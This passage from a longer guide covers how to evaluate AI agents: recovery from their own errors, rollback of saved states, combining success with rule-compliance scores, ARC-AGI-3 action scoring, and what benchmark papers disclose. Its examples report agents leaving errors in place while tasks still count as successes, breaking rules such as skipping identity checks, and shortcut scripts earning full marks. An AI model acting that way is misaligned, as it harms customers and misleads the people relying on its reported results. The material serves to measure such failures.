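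None of these benchmarks tested the same agents on planted faults and on their own errors, so nobody has directly measured how well recovery from one predicts recovery from the other. There is good reason to doubt that the link is strong, because a planted fault usually produces a failed call or a missing confirmation, while an agent's own error often looks like success. In one of Dokme and colleagues' examples, an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line and the tool reports success.

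Dokme and colleagues collected 129 errors from agents' ordinary attempts at τ²-bench, BFCL and AppWorld tasks. They restored the state just after each error and had different models continue from there, so they could compare the models on the same errors. A complete recovery requires the agent to correct the error, leave other protected data intact and finish the task. If the task involves a user, the agent must also tell the user about the error.

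| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: fully recovered | All 12 models: corrected | All 12 models: fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| A notice that an error occurred | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| The location of the error | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| A repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

(GPT-6.1-sol was the best of the 12, but it didn't attempt the AppWorld errors, so the columns cover slightly different sets.)

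These rates look low partly because some errors had no fix. On the τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a known fix, the best model fully recovered in 54% of runs when it had a plan.

A notice made almost no difference, so natural errors can't be hard only because they are silent. Planted faults may also be easier to fix. An agent can often retry a failed call or use another function, whereas undoing a wrong change takes a specific action that the agent has to work out.

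The outcome score often did not show whether the agent had corrected its error. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 successful continuations left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. On τ²-bench, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 errors when given a repair plan, but never went on to complete the user's request.

Natural errors can also take longer to show. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared real failures of computer-use agents with the errors in three datasets used to train such agents. The datasets contained mostly simple, immediately obvious slips, such as a misplaced click. Real failures more often involved bad plans or a mistaken belief about progress, and some became visible only several steps later.

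Bu and colleagues replayed agents' errors and handed control to a model immediately or after one, three or five more steps. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55% of tasks when it took over immediately and 34% when it took over after five more steps. GPT-5.1's completion rate fell from 23% to 11%. A test that inserts an error and gives the agent control immediately would not measure this decline.

Agents recovered much more often in *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which found 1,403 errors in 1,259 ordinary runs. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors (52%) without help. The rate was 55% for desktop tasks and 33% for web tasks. This is compatible with the low rates in SecondChance because the two studies count different errors. Duan and colleagues include passing slips, such as typing an airport code into the browser's address bar, and count an error as resolved even if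 the task later fails. In SecondChance, Dokme and colleagues kept only errors that had changed something and still needed repair.

Even in SecondChance, most models continued from another model's mistake, so it doesn't quite test how an agent recovers from its own errors. A new model may recheck an assumption that the first would have kept. An airline could test whether its planted faults are a good substitute by saving the states that follow its own agent's mistakes, restarting different versions of the agent from each, and checking whether the versions rank in the same order as they do on the planted faults.

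### Undoing damage from outside the agent

A system that regularly saves copies of the work can undo damage the agent never noticed, but it has to choose the right copy. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) treats recoverability as a property of the system, which is recoverable if it can choose a justified restart point and a permitted next action, or stop when there is none.

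Suppose an agent editing a document saves copy A, which passes its checks, and then copy B, which fails one. If a tool then breaks down, a system that restores the newest copy will restart from B. Zhang and Liu tested that policy in four scripted cases and in 20 with documents written by a model. It restored the rejected copy all 24 times, but every final document was correct because later edits repaired the fault.

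Zhang and Liu built these cases so that the newest copy was always the wrong one. The results show that a good outcome can hide a bad restart, but not that bad restarts are common. Saved copies are still valuable because they reduce repeated work. After a failure at the eighth step, the system made 16 action attempts in total when it started over, compared with nine when it restored the last approved copy.

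Restoring a copy also can't reverse effects outside the system. If a refund request times out, the bank may already have paid. Rolling back the airline's database would erase the record of the request, and a retry could pay the customer twice. The safe response is to check with the bank or pass the case to a person, even though this leaves the task unfinished for now.

Zhang and Liu tested decisions about whether to continue or stop in 18 cases, each run twice. The system had to continue in six cases and stop in the other 12, either because earlier approvals had expired or because an external effect was uncertain. Their controller made the required choice in all 36 runs, under rules that Zhang and Liu had supplied. A system that always stopped would have been right in 24 runs without recovering any work, so an airline testing its own rollback system should score the cases that require continuing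 separately from those that require stopping.

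## How to change the suite and report its scores

A finished coverage table usually shows more gaps than an evaluator can fill. In the airline's table, nothing scored recovery, confirmation determined a tenth of the headline score, and the attack tests had no effect on that score. The airline can fill the gap for attacks without a new test by giving its existing results more prominence in the report.

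### Which gaps to fill

The first consideration is the total harm an unseen failure would do, which depends on how often it happens, how much harm it does each time, and whether anything else would catch it. A wrong refund amount may show up in the airline's accounts, but a skipped identity check leaves no trace until an impostor takes advantage of it.

The airline can estimate how often the habit occurs by reading a random sample of its existing logs. If the habit appears in none of 50 sampled runs, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval is still about 7%. That limit may be low enough to ignore a habit that wastes time, but not one that exposes customers' bookings.

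The behaviour also has to be measurable. Before anyone builds a grader, two people should label the same few dozen runs and narrow the question if they often disagree. The tasks must give the agent enough chances to show the behaviour, since three ambiguous requests can't produce a useful rate.

Some gaps need only a more thorough outcome check. In the Hugging Face guide *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman (2026) advise evaluators to check that results support the claims made. In their example, an agent estimates how many defects graphene has by fitting curves to the peaks in its spectra. According to *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of the guide, they tried a script that read the height of each peak without fitting any curves. It got the expected defect ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the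 ratio would have given it full marks. They added a check of the fitted values for each peak, which didn't require anyone to judge a trajectory.

### Does the new score add anything?

To find out, the evaluator scores the same runs both ways and looks at the correlation. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 runs, and the airline tries out two new checks:

| | Passed runs (80) | Failed runs (20) | Correlation with outcome |
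|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the right booking | 80 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Broke no rule | 40 | 10 | 0 |

The first check nearly duplicates the outcome score, so it adds little to a comparison of agents, though it may help explain failures. The second check is independent of the outcome, so the airline can't infer the agent's conduct from its success rate.

A low correlation with success is a good sign only if the judge is accurate, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The evaluator should therefore calibrate the judge first. The test should also use the conduct score alone, because a score that already requires success will correlate with it by construction.

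The evaluator then ranks several agents by each score. If the order changes, the evaluator can check whether the change is larger than the noise by drawing tasks at random with replacement, recalculating both rankings, and repeating this a thousand times. If two agents swap places in nearly half of the draws, the data don't establish which is better.

A new score can matter even if it doesn't change how the agents rank. An airline that requires 70% clean success before letting an agent work alone needs to know the agent's score as well as its rank.

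### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose agent A succeeds in 80% of its runs, and half of those successes are clean, meaning the agent broke no rules. Agent B succeeds in 70% of its runs, and 80% of those successes are clean. The airline could report these figures in separate columns, average them, or use a gate that counts only clean successes.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
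| Outcome alone | 80% | 70% | A |
| Separate columns | 80% success, 50% of successes clean | 70% success, 80% of successes clean | Depends on the reader |
| Average, half the weight on outcome | 65% | 75% | B |
| Average, 90% of the weight on outcome | 77% | 71% | A |
| Gate | 40% | 56% | B |

If the outcome has weight w, the two averages are equal when

0.8w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.7w + 0.8(1 − w),

which gives w = 0.75. Agent A wins if the outcome's weight is higher than that, and agent B wins if it is lower.

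That threshold depends on how the airline calculates the conduct score. If it averages the success rate with clean successes as a share of all runs (40% and 56%), the winner changes at a weight of about 0.62. With a weight of 0.7, the airline could therefore make either agent win by changing the denominator of the conduct score.

Averages also let strength on one measure make up for weakness on another. With equal weights, an agent that succeeded in only 30% of its runs, always cleanly, would score 65%, the same as A.

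### When each rule is justified

Separate columns are the best default for a public leaderboard, because its readers will weigh success and conduct differently. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses them for TAE-Bench, a benchmark of 191 long tasks, reporting accuracy, resource use, and a rate based on which tool calls obtained needed evidence or helped to obtain it. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also recommends a set of scores, including goal completion, recovery and safety violations, and advises choosing metrics that match what a benchmark claims to measure. The drawback is that readers must still weigh the columns themselves, and may look only at the first.

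A weighted average makes sense when someone can justify its weights. Suppose the airline values each successful run at $10 and estimates that a violation in a successful run costs it c dollars. Over 100 runs, A is worth 800 − 40c dollars and B is worth 700 − 14c, so B is better if a violation costs more than about $3.85. A dollar cost is easier to debate than a weight of 0.75 because the airline can look up what complaints and wrong refunds have cost it.

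The gate is the special case in which a violation costs as much as a success is worth. With c at $10, A is worth $400 and B is worth $560, in the same proportion as their gated scores. If a violation costs $50, B breaks even and A loses $1,200. A gate can therefore be too lenient as well as too strict. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average for the related reason that good average behaviour can hide rare catastrophes.

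A violation belongs in the gate if the company would reject the result on learning of it. The airline's gate should therefore include a skipped identity check but not an unnecessary search. Cao and colleagues' gate for τ-bench included any wrong statement, however small, which suits a strict audit better than a purchasing decision.

Gates also don't change the scores of failed runs. An agent that fails and cancels a stranger's booking gets the same zero as one that fails and does nothing. Anyone who uses a gate should therefore also publish the violation rate over all runs.

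*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, applies such a gate. A judge-graded task passes only if it meets every correctness and safety criterion. But in the documented procedure, the judge inspects the finished files or the state of the application, so it could miss a prohibited step that left no trace there, even though the safety criteria are meant to cover such steps.

### The price of a more complete score

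Extra checks cost money to build and run. TAE-Bench, for example, relied on people to map out the evidence an agent might legitimately need for its tasks. An airline can limit the expense by running coded rules on every log and sending only a random sample to an LLM judge. The sample gives an unbiased estimate of the violation rate, but the airline can't use it to pass or fail every run.

The new scores may also be noisier. With 100 independent runs per agent, A leads on outcomes by 10 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. After gating, B leads by 16 points, with a margin of about 14. The gated comparison is clearer here despite its wider margin, because the gap is larger.

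Judging errors can undo that advantage. If the judge detects 90% of violations and clears 90% of clean successes, it will score A at 40% and B at about 52%. The gap shrinks to 12 points and is no longer clearly different from zero.

All-or-nothing grading also magnifies small error rates. If a judge is right about 98% of the criteria that a good run meets, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass only about 82% of good runs on a task with ten criteria (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). This is another reason to include few criteria in a gate.

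Any choice of weights is arbitrary, including the zero weight that outcome scoring gives to conduct. The evaluator can at least fix the weights before seeing the results and report the weight at which the winner changes. If A wins only when the outcome's weight exceeds 0.75, readers can decide whether they would weight the outcome that heavily.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3, a prominent benchmark, includes the agent's process in its single headline score. Its games come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. Reasoning and tool calls that don't affect the game aren't counted.

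If a typical person needs h actions to complete a level and the agent completes it in a actions, ARC Prize's examples imply that the level score is

min[(h/a)², 1.15].

An agent that takes 20 actions on a level where a person takes 10 scores 25% on that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 5 counts five times as much as level 1, and it can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. An agent that completes only the first four of five levels can get at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 66.7%. The headline score is the average over all games.

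Agents can get the same score for different reasons. An agent that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and so does an agent that matches people on a quarter of the games and completes no levels in the rest. Publishing the completion rate next to the headline score would distinguish them.

The formula also depends on choices that could reasonably have been different. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best human player on each level. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route, so ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would lower an otherwise excellent overall score by less.

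Suppose five people complete a level in 8, 9, 12, 15 and 20 actions. An agent that needs 12 would have scored 56% under the old baseline and scores 100% under the new one. Across the benchmark, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence on whether counting actions adds information. Once leading models understood a game, they generally played it about as efficiently as people, though the foundation had expected that AI systems might still need many more actions. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

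For such models, completion already predicts most of the score. The cap hides much of the remaining variation, because an agent reaches 1.15 with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and an agent that used half as many would get the same score for the level. A separate column for the number of actions would show the difference.

The single number is still defensible here for two reasons. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a human, so the benchmark is partly meant to measure efficiency, and code can count actions exactly. An airline has less reason to copy the formula, which would penalise a careful agent for looking up a booking twice.

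The scaffold affected the result much more than the formula change did. GPT-6 Astra's best score with a standard scaffold was 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000. Its best score rose to 99.9%, at a cost of about $19,000, with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize now reports both conditions and labels them.

### What benchmark papers disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports of SWE-bench Verified scores that named the same model but differed by about ten points. The scaffolds also differed, and neither report gave enough detail to show whether the scores were comparable.

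Moghadasi and Ghaderi then examined eight agent benchmark papers and four papers on older benchmarks without tools or environments, such as tests of short programs or school mathematics. They gave each field 0 if the information was absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if disclosed.

| Field | Agent papers | Older benchmark papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
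| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Average** | **0.38** | **0.66** |

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models or fully identified its software environment. Full identification requires a digest, a fingerprint calculated from the environment's contents. Several papers gave only a tag, which can later point to different software.

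The audit was a pilot in which one person scored each paper once, and some of the scoring is inconsistent. MBPP, one of the older benchmarks, got full marks for cost because its paper reports the compute used for training, but the SWE-bench paper reports this too and got a zero. Giving MBPP a zero as well would lower the older papers' average to about 0.59, which still leaves a large gap.

Leaving out the scaffold field would lower the agent papers' average slightly, to 0.36, because the papers did even worse on the other fields taken together. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest instead that the scaffold field pulled the average down.

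The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so later reports of results may disclose more. It doesn't cover whether anyone published trajectories or said what the benchmark leaves unscored. On that last point, slides for *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* report that 80% of the benchmarks checked did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design and implementation.

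### What to publish

The late-2026 guides favour reporting more than an average. In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) recommends outputs that help diagnose failures, a pilot that checks judges' scores against human scores, and control submissions to test the grader. For the airline, a control could be a run that does nothing or one that skips the identity check, since the correct score for each is known in advance.

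A useful report would include the following:

- **Trajectories:** In the Hugging Face example, 13 runs by the model gpt-oss-120b failed. The traces showed that 11 of them had produced no results file and only two had fitted the peaks badly, which call for different remedies. Each line of a log should also record which program wrote it, since Liu found graders' actions mixed in with agents' own.
- **Versions:** Readers need the version of the tasks, the grader and the scaffold, a digest of the environment, the model's exact name and the date of the runs. Time limits matter too. The Korean summary cites an audit in which changing the scaffold lowered accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, although the gap narrowed when agents had more time.
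- **The share of runs graded:** *Roller* (2026), a tool for collecting agent runs, records a valid zero as a score but a grader crash as "unscored". If 60 of 100 runs pass, 30 fail and 10 are unscored, the success rate is between 60% and 70%. Reporting 67% (60 of 90) assumes that the ungraded runs were typical.
- **Repeated runs:** The report should give the number of successes for each task, so that readers can calculate pass^k themselves. It should calculate intervals over tasks, because repeated runs of one task aren't independent.
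- **Judge calibration:** For each question, the report should give the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the number of human-labelled runs behind them, and the judge's exact prompt and model.
- **Cost:** This means tokens, time and dollars for the agents, with the cost of grading listed separately.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide a template for much of this information and recommend that the evaluation software fill it in automatically. They found omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers, so better record-keeping may help more than stricter review.

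Publishing everything can spoil a benchmark, because future models may train on the tasks, which published trajectories usually reveal. According to the Korean summary, Ghosh and colleagues suggest that evaluators who keep their tasks private should still publish the scaffold, the grading method and the reasons for the tasks' design. An airline would also have to remove customers' details from its logs, or use only simulated customers.

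The report also needs a coverage statement, which tells readers what they can't conclude from the score. *AGIBenchmark* does some of this by warning that a clean record on its tasks is not a test against attackers. The airline's statement could read:

> The headline score is the share of runs that ended with the correct booking records and broke none of our four critical rules. We report resistance to hidden instructions separately. Some tasks give the agent a chance to correct its own mistakes, but we don't score whether it does, so these results don't show that it can repair a wrong cancellation. We have not tested group bookings or phone calls.

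### When to repeat the survey

A coverage table goes out of date when the claim changes. If the airline also lets its refund agent issue vouchers, the airline should start again from the claim, because the new tool creates new ways to fail. A change to the refund policy may affect only a few axes. When a grader is updated, someone must recheck the codes that depend on it, even if the benchmark's name stays the same.

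The airline should also repeat the survey after any serious mistake that the suite should have predicted but didn't. The table may lack an axis for that mistake, or a coder may have given a 2 to a benchmark that deserved a 1.

Rapid progress is another reason to repeat the survey regularly. Leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% within the year. Once the best agents all score near the maximum, a benchmark no longer helps anyone choose between them. An annual survey is a sensible minimum for a suite that seems stable.

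Anyone who repeats a survey of the whole field should recode some of the earlier benchmarks under the new rules. Otherwise, an apparent rise in recovery tests might only reflect a broader definition of recovery.
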